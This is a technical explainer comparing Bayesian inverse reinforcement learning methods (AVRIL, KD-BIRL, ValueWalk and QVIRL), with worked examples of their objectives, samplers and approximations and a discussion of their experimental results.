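Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, and a state has two actions with current Q-values of 2 and 1. The demonstrator chose the first, and the demonstrator's next action has a Q-value of 1.5. The first action has probability 0.73, and the implied reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65. If the encoder gives a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.5, the likelihood term pushes the first Q-value up with a slope of 0.27, while the consistency term pushes it down with a slope of 0.45 because the implied reward is above the encoder's mean. The Q-value therefore falls, even though the demonstrator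 chose that action. The encoder's mean rises at the same time, which brings it closer to the implied reward.

The training loop never solves an MDP. Training one network takes minutes in the environments that Chan and van der Schaar used, and they estimate that MCMC would take longer by a factor of roughly the number of samples it needs.

### Why the objective is no longer an ELBO

The ELBO averages the log-likelihood over rewards drawn from q, but the likelihood term in AVRIL's objective contains Q_θ and no reward, so there is nothing to average over. In *X-KD*, Cai and Yuan (2026) reuse the objective to train small language models on the output of larger ones. They also point out that its likelihood term is inconsistent with the ELBO, but argue that the objective's third term indirectly corrects this by making the Q-values depend on the reward distribution.

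The repair is only partial because φ doesn't appear in the likelihood term, so the demonstrations can influence the encoder only through δ, a single number for each recorded step. In ordinary variational inference, the likelihood limits how wide q can get, because a wider q includes more rewards that explain the demonstrations badly. The width therefore reflects how many different rewards fit. AVRIL has only one set of Q-values at any time and never measures how well a second reward function would fit. Raising its objective also isn't guaranteed to bring q closer to the reward posterior.

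Q-learning normally works towards a fixed reward, but *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that the reward here keeps changing while the Q-network trains, which is a further complication in practice.

### What the consistency weight does

If the likelihood doesn't set the width of the distribution, something else must, and a short calculation shows that it is mostly λ. Consider one state-action pair with prior N(0,1) and an implied reward of 0. Write v for the encoder's variance σ². The KL divergence between N(μ,v) and the prior, which Chan and van der Schaar use in their own proofs, is ½(μ² + v − log v − 1). The best mean is clearly 0, and the parts of the objective that contain v are then

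½ log v − ½ v − (λ/2) log v

The first two come from the KL term and the third from the consistency term. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − λ)/(2v) = ½, so

v = 1 − λ

The standard deviation is 0.95 at λ = 0.1, hardly narrower than the prior. It falls to 0.32 at λ = 0.9 and approaches 0 as λ approaches 1. When λ exceeds 1, the objective has no maximum because it keeps growing as v shrinks, and the encoder collapses to a point estimate.

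This formula doesn't depend on the number of visits. If the demonstrator passes through the same pair n times, all three terms grow n-fold and the maximum stays where it was, so the encoder is exactly as uncertain after a hundred visits as after one. By contrast, someone who starts from N(0,1) and measures a quantity n times, with noise of variance 1, ends up with a variance of 1/(1 + n), which is 0.5 after one measurement and 0.01 after 99. Potential shaping leaves some uncertainty about rewards however many demonstrations there are, but more data should still narrow the distribution. AVRIL's fails to narrow because its objective subtracts the KL divergence from the prior at every recorded step, so the prior gains weight as fast as the data do. The ELBO subtracts it only once, so a large data set eventually outweighs it.

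An implied reward other than 0 makes the distribution wider. The best mean is λδ/(v + λ), which lies between the prior mean and the implied reward, and the variance v is greater than 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the mean is 0.40. The variance is 0.74, compared with 0.5 when δ = 0. Among the states the demonstrator visited, the encoder's uncertainty is therefore greatest for those that seem to matter most.

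The threshold is λ = 1 for the objective as printed, but summing the terms differently changes it. If an implementation counts the KL divergence once per state-action pair but the consistency term once per visit, the variance after n visits is 1 − nλ, which reaches zero at n = 1/λ. If the reward depends only on the state and the consistency term is summed over five actions for each KL term, the threshold is λ = 0.2.

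Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found a low threshold in practice. They ran AVRIL on a 3 × 3 gridworld, modifying it to sum the KL and consistency terms over all state-action pairs, including those the demonstrator never tried. At λ = 0.1 the result was essentially the prior. At λ = 0.5 the standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine states, where the formula above predicts a reduction of at most 30%, which suggests that the terms carried different weights in their code. They used λ = 0.2 for their main run and remark that the AVRIL paper does not explain how to choose it. λ largely determines the width of every credible interval, and users have no obvious way to check it on a data set without known rewards.

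### Behavioural cloning with a penalty

Without its second and third terms, AVRIL is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as a classification problem: given the state, predict the demonstrator's action. The Q-values play the part of logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. What the other two terms add is the subject of Chan and van der Schaar's Proposition 1. It assumes that the encoder's mean equals the implied reward exactly. The KL term then becomes

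½ (Q_θ(s,a) − γ Q_θ(s',a'))² + g(v), with g(v) = ½(v − log v − 1)

The first part is a squared penalty on the implied reward, so the Q-network has to fit the demonstrator's actions without implying large rewards. Earlier imitation methods used similar penalties to give a classifier information about successor states. Chan and van der Schaar call this one a sparsity regulator, although a squared penalty shrinks all rewards somewhat and doesn't usually set most of them to zero. At a finite λ, the penalty is weaker than the proposition suggests, because the encoder's mean falls short of the implied reward. In the example with δ = 1, only 40% of the penalty remains.

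They argue that the penalty need not bias the policy. Adding the same constant to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged, and the consistency term only fixes that constant so that the logits can be read as Q-values.

However, the same freedom is a problem for inferring the reward. Suppose each recorded state has only one recorded action, as is nearly always the case when states are continuous. Subtracting the recorded action's Q-value from all of a Q-network's values in each recorded state leaves the policy unchanged, but it makes every recorded action's Q-value, and so every implied reward, 0. In the three-cell corridor, stepping right has a Q-value of 9 in the middle cell and 10 in the right-hand cell. After the subtraction both are 0, and the implied reward in the right-hand cell drops from 1 to 0.

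For λ below 1, a flexible enough Q-network can maximise the whole objective by imitating perfectly while the encoder returns N(0, 1 − λ) at every recorded step, whatever the demonstrator's goals were. The KL and consistency terms take their highest possible values in this solution.

The subtraction, a case of potential shaping, shifts the evidence about the demonstrator's goals onto the actions the demonstrator did not take, which now have negative implied rewards. Exact Bayesian inference would also require those rewards to be plausible under the prior. AVRIL never evaluates them because its sum includes only recorded steps. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested a modified version that does evaluate them, but it needs the transition probabilities.

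In practice, training may not come close to this solution, because networks of limited size can't shift the Q-values freely in every state and gradient ascent from a random start may end somewhere else. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the learned rewards are informative, and one of the medical experiments provides relevant evidence.

### Intensive-care records

Chan and van der Schaar took their demonstrations from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, with each patient's condition and treatment recorded at one-day intervals. In the smaller task, the policy decides whether to ventilate the patient. In the larger task, it also decides whether to give antibiotics, which makes four possible actions. The records contain no rewards, so they scored the policy by action matching, which measures how often it agrees with what clinicians did in held-out records.

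The table gives accuracy, AUC and average precision. For two actions, AUC is the chance that the policy ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. Average precision measures how reliable the positive predictions are, averaged over thresholds. ValueDICE is an adversarial imitation method, and RCAL is a classifier with a penalty on implied rewards. DSFN is an offline form of inverse reinforcement learning that returns a single reward. EDM (energy-based distribution matching) was then the state of the art in offline imitation.

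| Method | Accuracy, 2 actions | AUC, 2 actions | Precision, 2 actions | Accuracy, 4 actions | AUC, 4 actions | Precision, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.700 | 0.864 | 0.665 |
| ValueDICE | 0.879 | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.710 | 0.863 | 0.675 |
| RCAL | 0.870 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.702 | 0.865 | 0.669 |
| DSFN | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.885 | 0.683 | 0.856 | 0.670 |
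| EDM | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.682 |
| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.754 | 0.884 | 0.708 |
| Policy retrained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.927 | 0.718 | 0.864 | 0.665 |

AVRIL has the highest accuracy in both tasks. With two actions, its lead over EDM is 0.009, less than the ±0.011 margin on EDM's score, and EDM has the better AUC. With four actions, the lead is much clearer, at 0.754 to 0.716 with margins below 0.01. The extra terms therefore seem to help imitation, at least on these records. But behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, matches 87% of the ventilation decisions, so a high score here is weak evidence about the learned rewards.

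The last row shows a more direct test of the reward. Chan and van der Schaar discarded AVRIL's policy and trained a new Q-network offline on the learned reward. The new policy does worse than AVRIL's but is about as accurate as behavioural cloning, so the encoder had not learned the uninformative solution described above.

This test is still lenient. If the reward can depend on the action, a function that assigns 1 to whatever clinicians usually do in a given state would also pass, without explaining why they do it. A reward that depends only on the state can't directly reward the usual action. Chan and van der Schaar note that such a reward forces the policy to account for the dynamics, whereas a state-action reward absorbs some of that information, which hurts the policy but may make the reward easier to interpret.

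They also looked at what the encoder had learned. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rose steeply as blood oxygen fell below the intensive-care average. When they replaced the encoder with a linear function of the patient's state, blood pressure had the largest effect. Both findings make medical sense, and a pure imitation method wouldn't have produced them in this form. However, they concern the size of the reward, not the encoder's uncertainty about it.

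### Three control tasks

The control experiments do have known rewards. They use three standard simulations: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Acrobot (swinging a two-part arm above a given height) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). Each learner received 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories, drawn from 1,000 that a trained reinforcement-learning agent produced. To make the data scarcer, Chan and van der Schaar kept only every 20th step in CartPole and Acrobot and every fifth in LunarLander. They ran each trained policy for 300 episodes and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

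AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level in all three tasks, though it sometimes needed more trajectories than the specialised imitation methods. All the methods compared, including behavioural cloning, can reach that level with enough data. The apprentice policy comes from the Q-network alone, so we can't tell from its returns whether the encoder's variance is right.

### The gridworld map

Chan and van der Schaar examined the uncertainty itself in only one of the original experiments. It used a 10 × 10 gridworld with a reward of 1 in the bottom right-hand corner and 0 everywhere else, small enough for tables to replace both networks. They plotted the encoder's standard deviation in each cell next to a map of how often the demonstrator visited it. The standard deviation is close to its maximum in the upper right, where the demonstrator rarely went, and close to its minimum along most of the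 left edge and in the two rows above the bottom one, where the demonstrator went often. They conclude that the plot of standard deviations essentially shows the complement of the visits, as it should if the uncertainty comes from missing data.

The pattern is broadly as described, but some details don't fit. The goal is the most visited cell, yet its standard deviation is 0.5 on the map's scale, while many cells with less than half as many visits are at 0.0. The variance calculation would lead us to expect this, because the goal is the only cell with a large true reward. On a scale where the goal has a mean reward of 1, the encoder also assigns means of 0.8 and 0.5 to two cells whose true reward is zero, though neither has a low standard deviation.

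The gradual fall in standard deviation as visits increase is also a little surprising, since the printed objective has the same optimum for one visit as for a hundred. The code may have counted the KL divergence once per cell, which would give the variance 1 − nλ and a decline of roughly this shape. Or training may have stopped before the rarely visited cells had converged. In either case, the map depends on something other than the printed objective's optimum, and another implementation might not reproduce it.

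The map is scaled, so it shows which cells are more uncertain than others but not how wide any interval is. That ranking could still help decide where to collect more demonstrations. It doesn't show whether a 90% credible interval contains the true reward 90% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) later checked this against MCMC samples and found AVRIL overconfident.

The problem is also easier with a table than with a neural network. In a table, an unvisited cell has its own entry, which the demonstrations don't change. A neural encoder uses the same weights for every state, so fitting the visited states also changes its output elsewhere. No term pulls that output back towards the prior, because the objective sums only over recorded steps. In states unlike any in the data, where a warning matters most for safety, the reported uncertainty depends on how the network extrapolates.

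AVRIL has only a point estimate of each Q-value, so it provides no measure of confidence in the apprentice policy, even if its encoder is well calibrated. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) object that this gives up the Bayesian treatment at the centre of the algorithm. It is also a practical problem, because most methods for choosing the next demonstration to request require a measure of uncertainty in the Q-values or the policy. One can sample rewards from the encoder and solve the MDP for each, as Bajgar and colleagues (2026) did in their gridworlds, but this requires the planning that AVRIL was meant to avoid.

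## Can the posterior be sampled without planning at every step?

AVRIL avoids planning by not sampling, but MCMC methods can also avoid planning at every step. PolicyWalk plans at every step because it proposes a reward and then has to compute the Q-values needed to score it. One alternative does all its planning before the sampler starts, and another proposes Q-values and calculates the reward from them.

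### Planning in advance

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve a fixed set of MDPs beforehand. Their algorithm, KD-BIRL, draws k reward functions at random, finds the optimal policy for each, and records how an agent with that policy behaves. This gives a library of m steps (s_j, a_j), each labelled with the reward function R_j behind it. The sampler then judges a new reward by how agents with similar rewards behaved:

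p̂(s,a | R) = Σ_j w_j(R) K(d((s,a), (s_j,a_j)) / h), with w_j(R) = K(‖R − R_j‖ / h') / Σ_l K(‖R − R_l‖ / h')

Here d is the distance between two steps, and K(x) = exp(−x²/2) is a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidths h and h' set how quickly it falls. The estimate contains no Q-values, so the sampler never plans.

In the three-cell corridor, suppose the library holds equally long records of two agents. The first has reward 1 in the right-hand cell, and the second has reward 1 in the left-hand cell. The sampler proposes rewards of 0.2 on the left, 0 in the middle and 0.8 on the right. With h' = 0.5, the first agent gets 92% of the weight. Suppose also that steps to the right from the middle make up a fifth of the first agent's record and none of the second's, and that h is so small that only identical steps count. The estimated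 likelihood of such a step is then 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.18.

Unlike the Boltzmann likelihood, this one assumes that the demonstrator behaves like the agents in the library. It also depends on how often an agent reaches a state, so a demonstrator who starts somewhere unusual can look like one with a different goal.

On a 4 × 4 gridworld, KD-BIRL reached a lower policy loss than the original Bayesian algorithm for the same number of planning runs. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the original algorithm's sampler does not have time to converge in so few runs.

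#### Why it stays small

Kernel estimates work badly in many dimensions because hardly any library reward is close to a given candidate. Even a 5 × 5 gridworld with three possible reward levels per cell has 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, reward functions to plan for. Mandyam and colleagues prove that, as the demonstrations and the library both grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on rewards that reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. The proof requires a library that covers the reward space, and it doesn't give a rate of concentration.

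The formula also gives the same likelihood to some rewards that produce different behavior. Suppose the sampler adds a reward of 5 in the middle cell of the corridor. This moves the candidate away from both library rewards, but both kernel values shrink by the same factor, so the weights stay at 92% and 8%. The likelihood doesn't change, although an agent with this reward would keep returning to the middle. In general, with Gaussian kernels and Euclidean distance, a library of k rewards can distinguish candidates along at most k − 1 directions in reward space, and the demonstrations have no influence along the others.

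The paper's revised version, *KD-BIRL* (2023), uses a library of three rewards for the 5 × 5 gridworld, so at least 23 of the 25 directions in reward space depend on the prior alone. The posterior mean was highest in the correct corner but wrong in some other cells, which Mandyam and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning 25 separate parameters. For a 2 × 2 gridworld, they use a library of two rewards, each favouring one of the first two cells, and report a posterior concentrated around the true reward. With that library, the rewards of the other two cells cancel out of the printed formula, so the experiment may have used more than the paper describes.

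Their remedy is to make the reward linear in a few features. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, a neural network compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. The library came from four tasks with known reward weights, just enough to cover the three feature dimensions. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps, KD-BIRL had a lower policy loss than AVRIL in all four settings. But KD-BIRL also had more information, since AVRIL was given either nothing about the four known tasks or only the mean and variance of their rewards. The revised version suggests that hospitals might already have data from such tasks, because clinical notes often state the goal of a treatment.

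The original version also argued that likelihoods built on Q-values can lead to irrational updates, in which weaker evidence raises a probability more than stronger evidence would. However, its counterexample miscalculates e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) as 0.387. The correct value is 0.269, which is below the 0.378 it is compared with, as a rational update requires. The example therefore gives no reason to avoid Q-values.

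### From Q-values back to rewards

Bajgar and colleagues (2024) keep the Boltzmann likelihood and reverse the order of the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, moves through tables of Q-values and gets the reward for each table from the inverse Bellman operator:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) max over a' of Q(s',a')

Everything on the right is known once the sampler has proposed a table, so a single pass gives the reward, whereas planning takes many.

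Any table of Q-values satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward that this formula gives, and that equation has only one solution for a given reward. Every reward function therefore comes from exactly one table. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) had already used a one-to-one map of this kind, with a softened maximum, to imitate an expert by learning a single Q-function, whereas ValueWalk uses one to sample many Q-functions.

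One step of the sampler goes as follows.

1. Propose a new table of Q-values.
2. Apply the inverse Bellman operator to get the matching rewards.
3. Score the rewards with the prior and the Q-values with the Boltzmann likelihood. Multiply the two, together with a correction factor explained below.
4. Accept or reject the Q-values and the rewards together.

Suppose state A has two actions, staying in A or going to state B, and B has a single action that loops back to B. The sampler proposes Q-values of 4 for staying, 5 for going and 5 for looping. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are:

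- Stay: 4 − 0.9 × 5 = −0.5
- Go: 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5
- Loop: 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5

If β = 1 and the demonstrator went from A to B once, the likelihood is e⁵/(e⁴ + e⁵) = 0.73. With a standard normal prior on each reward, the prior density is proportional to exp(−½ × 0.75) = 0.69.

The table must have as many entries as the reward function. In this example, the two actions in A have different rewards, so no reward that depends only on the state could produce these Q-values. When the reward does depend only on the state, ValueWalk samples one value per state instead of one per action. If the dynamics are unknown, it can sample the transition probabilities along with the Q-values.

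### The determinant

The prior is a density over rewards, but the walk takes place among Q-values, and the operator compresses some regions more than others. The sampler has to correct for this. In matrix form the operator is R = (I − γP)Q, where P holds the probability of moving from each state-action pair to each next state followed by the best action there. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) uses the same form for a fixed policy and shows that the matrix is invertible. The prior density over Q-values is then

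p_Q(Q) = p_R(R) det(I − γP)

In the example, going is the better action in A. The matrix is triangular, with 1, 1 and 0.1 on the diagonal, so its determinant is 0.1. If staying were better, a stay would lead to another stay, so the diagonal would be 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and the determinant 0.01.

Leaving out this factor of ten can distort the samples. Suppose the sampler proposes to swap the two Q-values in A, which makes staying worth 5 and going worth 4. The two rewards in A also swap, so the prior density over rewards stays the same, while the likelihood of the observed step falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The sampler should accept the swap with probability 0.037, but without the determinant it would do so with probability 0.37. Before any demonstrations, the normal prior makes staying and going equally likely to be the better action, but a sampler that left out the determinant would give staying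 a 91% chance of being better.

Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless found that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. The two results are compatible because the determinant depends on the Q-values only through which actions are best. It is the same for all rewards with the same optimal policy, so it affects only the relative weight of different optimal policies. In a deterministic environment, it is the product of 1 − γ^L over the loops of length L in which the optimal policy can end. Staying in A creates a second loop, which adds a second factor of 0.1.

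The 3 × 3 gridworld has a terminal goal state, and the demonstrator headed for it, so most plausible rewards probably lead the agent to the goal from every state without loops. A few observations can also outweigh the error. Each observed move from A to B favours the original table over the swapped one by 2.7 to 1, so three moves are enough to overcome a factor of ten. Leaving out the determinant is riskier when the demonstrations miss large parts of the environment, because the best actions there remain uncertain and the number of loops can vary.

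Bajgar and colleagues prove that, with the determinant included, the long-run distribution of the rewards produced along the walk is the reward posterior. The determinant takes a lot of computation for a large table, but the sampler can reuse it until the best action in some state changes.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

ValueWalk proposes Q-values with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the slope of the posterior. If it proposed them at random, large steps would mostly be rejected and small steps would barely move, as in PolicyWalk.

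*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (Mukherjee and Vats, 2026) explains HMC with a ball in a frictionless bowl. The height of the bowl at each point is minus the log of the probability density, so probable values lie at the bottom. The sampler gives the ball a random push, lets it roll for a while and proposes the point it reaches.

For a standard normal distribution, the height is x²/2 plus a constant. A ball that starts at x₀ with momentum p₀ is at x₀ cos t + p₀ sin t after time t. If it starts at 2 with momentum −2, it reaches −2.65 after two time units, on the far side of the distribution. In many dimensions, a sampler would usually reject a random jump of that length. The ideal version of HMC always accepts this move because the ball's total energy has not changed.

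Most distributions have no such formula, so the computer moves the ball in short steps, using the gradient at each one. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) describes the usual scheme, the leapfrog method. The steps introduce small errors in the energy, and an accept-or-reject test corrects for them. Bajgar and colleagues add the no-U-turn sampler (NUTS), which stops the ball when its path starts to double back.

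The gradient is easy to compute because the reward is a simple function of the Q-values. The only difficulty is the maximum, since the determinant jumps when the best action changes. Bajgar and colleagues replace the maximum with a softmax average of the next state's Q-values, whose sharpness is set separately from β. This makes the reward inexact. In the example, a sharpness of 1 gives a reward of −0.26 for staying instead of −0.5, while at a sharpness of 10 the error is below 0.0001. The determinant formula also becomes approximate, because the softmax weights vary with the Q-values.

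### How much faster is it?

The speed-up could come from HMC or from working with Q-values. To separate these effects, Bajgar and colleagues also built PolicyWalk-HMC, which still plans for every reward but uses gradients for its proposals. They ran all three samplers on gridworlds of three sizes with known dynamics. The table gives seconds per effective sample. An effective sample carries as much information as one independent draw, so a thousand nearly identical samples may amount to only a few effective samples.

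| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On a gridworld with 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. HMC accounts for a factor of about 13, and using Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. ValueWalk's time hardly grows between 36 and 144 states, but the tests covered only three sizes of one gridworld, which is too few to establish how it scales.

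The faster sampler, ValueWalk, also appears to sample the same posterior as PolicyWalk. On the smallest grid, Bajgar and colleagues compared 1,000 ValueWalk samples with a million from PolicyWalk and found no significant difference in the distribution of any of the nine rewards. They compared each state's reward separately, so the test does not cover correlations between rewards.

The advantage may not carry over to rewards with few parameters. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses ValueWalk where every state has its own random reward, but PolicyWalk for a more structured environment. This is probably because when two or three numbers determine the whole reward function, almost no table of Q-values corresponds to an allowed reward, so it is simpler to sample those numbers and plan.

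### Continuous states

No table can list continuous states, so ValueWalk samples the weights θ of a network Q_θ that outputs the Q-values. The likelihood still comes from the Q-values at the demonstrated steps. For the prior, the algorithm needs a finite set of evaluation points, such as the demonstrated steps themselves, and computes the reward at each:

R(s,a) = Q_θ(s,a) − γ × (average over sampled successors s' of max over a' of Q_θ(s',a'))

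The printed algorithm leaves out γ here, but the equation in the main text includes it. The prior is a Gaussian process under which similar states tend to have similar rewards, and it assigns a joint density to the rewards at all the evaluation points. Bajgar and colleagues set the distance over which rewards count as similar by hand, at roughly the typical change in a feature over one time step.

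The successors can come from a simulator or a learned model of the environment. A learner with only recorded data uses the one recorded next state, as AVRIL does and as ValueWalk does in its control experiments. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) point out that this is exact only in deterministic environments. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, the correct amount to subtract at γ = 0.9 is 4.5. A single recorded successor gives 9 or 0, so the reward comes out 4.5 too low or 4.5 too high. These errors can partly average out over many similar transitions.

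The prior also applies only at the evaluation points. Elsewhere, the network can imply rewards that the prior would consider absurd.

The continuous algorithm has no determinant to correct the density either, because the number of network weights generally differs from the number of evaluation points, so the matrix is not square. Apart from the reward prior, the sampler treats all weight settings as equally likely. Its posterior therefore depends on the size and design of the network, which are unrelated to the demonstrator.

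Running the sampler longer does not remove these errors, because it only samples more accurately from a distribution that differs somewhat from the reward posterior. The guarantee that enough computation yields the true posterior holds for the tabular version with known dynamics and an exact maximum.

### Three control tasks

Bajgar and colleagues (2024) tested the continuous version on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, using the same demonstrations that Chan and van der Schaar had used for AVRIL. The learners received between 1 and 15 trajectories and had no access to a simulator. The apprentice policy takes the action with the highest median Q-value across the posterior samples.

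With 15 trajectories, both ValueWalk and AVRIL come close to the expert, but ValueWalk needs fewer to do so. Bajgar and colleagues suggest this is because it tracks uncertainty in the Q-values. To support this, they measured how well each method predicted the expert's actions in 100 held-out trajectories. With more data, ValueWalk's predictions improved and became more certain, as they should in a Bayesian method. AVRIL's predictions tended to become less certain, and their accuracy improved consistently only in LunarLander, where the average log probability started at about −10, equivalent to a probability of 0.00005 for an action that the expert took.

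This is good evidence that AVRIL overfits small data sets and ValueWalk does not. It is weaker evidence that ValueWalk's posterior is accurate, because averaging over many different networks would probably improve predictions even if the spread of those networks did not match the true posterior. The two methods also differ in their priors and network sizes. Size alone is unlikely to explain the result, since AVRIL did about as well or worse when Bajgar and colleagues gave it networks as small as ValueWalk's.

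ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, using a single NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card for the larger data sets, while AVRIL converged in 1 to 5 minutes. After training, choosing an action takes less than a millisecond. The networks had one layer of 8 units for CartPole, one of 16 for Acrobot and two of 24 for LunarLander. With one output per action, the largest has about 900 weights, whereas a standard network for Atari games has more than a million. Bajgar and colleagues accept that larger problems will need methods that use less computation, and they see ValueWalk partly as a source of reference posteriors for testing those methods.

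## Can a variational method also represent uncertainty about Q-values?

ValueWalk represents uncertainty about Q-values, which AVRIL does not, but it needed 2 to 19 hours to sample networks with fewer than a thousand weights. In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues presented Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which fits a distribution over Q-values by gradient descent instead of sampling. It computes rewards from the Q-values with the inverse Bellman operator, so it needs no planning and no second network for the reward. Outside Atari, each training run took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core.

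### A distribution over Q-values

QVIRL's network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and an embedding e, which is a short vector of learned features (four numbers in the experiments). A kernel k then converts the distance between two embeddings into a correlation. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) use a radial-basis-function kernel, which gives 1 for identical embeddings and falls smoothly towards 0 as they move apart. The covariance of two Q-values is

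Cov(Q_i, Q_j) = σ_i σ_j k(e_i, e_j)

The means and covariances define a joint Gaussian over the Q-values of any finite set of state-action pairs, so the state space can be continuous. Training adjusts the embeddings, so the network can learn that two situations have related values even if they look different. On a small grid, a list of means and a full covariance matrix can replace the network.

A two-state example shows why the correlations matter. Suppose state A leads to state B, B loops back to itself, and both rewards have independent standard normal priors. At γ = 0.9, B's Q-value is ten times its reward, so its standard deviation is 10. A's Q-value is its own reward plus 0.9 times B's Q-value, which gives a standard deviation of 9.1. The two Q-values have a correlation of 0.99 because nearly all the uncertainty in both comes from B's reward.

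When A's reward is calculated from the Q-values with their correlation included, its standard deviation is 1, as it should be. A model that kept both Q-values' standard deviations but treated the Q-values as independent would give 12.8. It could match the prior on rewards only by greatly understating the uncertainty about the Q-values.

The kernel's output is never negative, so the network can't represent a negative correlation between two Q-values, although the rewards calculated from them can be negatively correlated.

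### The value of the next state

The inverse Bellman operator computes a reward by subtracting the highest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian and has no simple formula in general. QVIRL could estimate it by sampling, but Bajgar and colleagues avoid sampling during training because it is slow and can make the gradients noisy.

They use an approximation from operations research instead. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the moments of the maximum of two jointly normal variables. Write ω² for the variance of their difference and ν for (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω. With Φ and φ as the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal, the maximum has

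mean m = μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν)

variance = (μ₁² + σ₁²)Φ(ν) + (μ₂² + σ₂²)Φ(−ν) + (μ₁ + μ₂)ωφ(ν) − m²

Suppose the next state has two actions with independent Q-values, distributed as N(1,1) and N(0,1). Then ω = 1.41 and ν = 0.71, and the maximum has a mean of 1.20 and a variance of 0.76. The mean is above 1 because the second action sometimes has the higher Q-value.

For more than two actions, Clark's method treats the maximum of the first two Q-values as Gaussian, then takes the maximum of that and the third Q-value, and so on. The Gaussian approximation is the only source of error, and the error is often small. For three independent standard normal variables, the method gives a mean of 0.848 and a variance of 0.547, while the exact values are 0.846 and 0.559.

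Bajgar and colleagues also tried a simpler "max-mean" rule, which uses the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. In the two-action example, it gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The rule never overestimates the expected value of the next state, so any error overestimates the reward, here by 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. On a 3 × 3 gridworld, it made a visible difference in only two states, where the best next action was uncertain. They found that it works well in most cases and recommend starting with it when reimplementing QVIRL.

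The reward's variance also depends on how the next state's value varies with the current Q-value. To account for this, the algorithm treats the maximum of the next state's Q-values as a weighted average of them. Each weight roughly reflects the chance that its action is best, so the weights in the example are 0.76 and 0.24.

Suppose the current Q-value is distributed as N(2,1), and its covariances with the next state's two Q-values are 0.8 and 0.3. Its covariance with their maximum is then 0.76 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.68. The reward has a mean of 2 − 0.9 × 1.20 = 0.92 and a variance of 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.81 × 0.76 = 0.39. If the covariances were zero, the variance would be 1.62.

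### The probability of the demonstrator's action

The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of an action for known Q-values. QVIRL has a distribution over Q-values, so it needs the average of that probability, and this integral has no known closed form either. Bajgar and colleagues take an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, who developed it for image classifiers and similar networks:

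p(a|s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp( −β(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + (3/π²) β² v_ab) )

Here v_ab is the variance of the difference between the Q-values of a and b. The formula divides each difference in mean Q-value by a number that grows with this uncertainty, which brings the probabilities closer together.

In the two-action example with β = 1, a point estimate using only the means gives the first action a probability of 0.731. The difference between the two Q-values has a variance of 2, so the formula divides the gap of 1 by 1.27 and gives 0.688. The exact average is 0.675. If the Q-values were correlated at 0.9, the variance of their difference would be 0.2, and the formula would give 0.725. The probability therefore depends on uncertainty about which action is better, not on uncertainty that all actions share.

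Lu and colleagues leave a precise analysis of the errors to future work. Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with 10,000-sample estimates for two actions and found it reasonably good, though worse at low correlations.

With three or more actions, the approximate probabilities may not add up to 1. For example, if the mean Q-values are 2, 0 and 0, and only the third Q-value is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3, the probabilities add up to 0.985. Lu and colleagues rescale them for this reason, but the likelihood printed in the QVIRL paper omits the rescaling.

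### The log of an average

QVIRL's loss is the negative log of these averaged probabilities, summed over the demonstrated steps, plus the KL divergence of the reward distribution from its prior. This resembles the negative of the ELBO, but the ELBO takes the log-probability of an action under each possible set of Q-values and then averages, which gives −0.49 in the example. QVIRL averages the probabilities before taking the log, which gives −0.39. The log of an average is never lower than the average of the logs, so QVIRL's objective, which Bajgar and colleagues call "ELBO-like", is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence.

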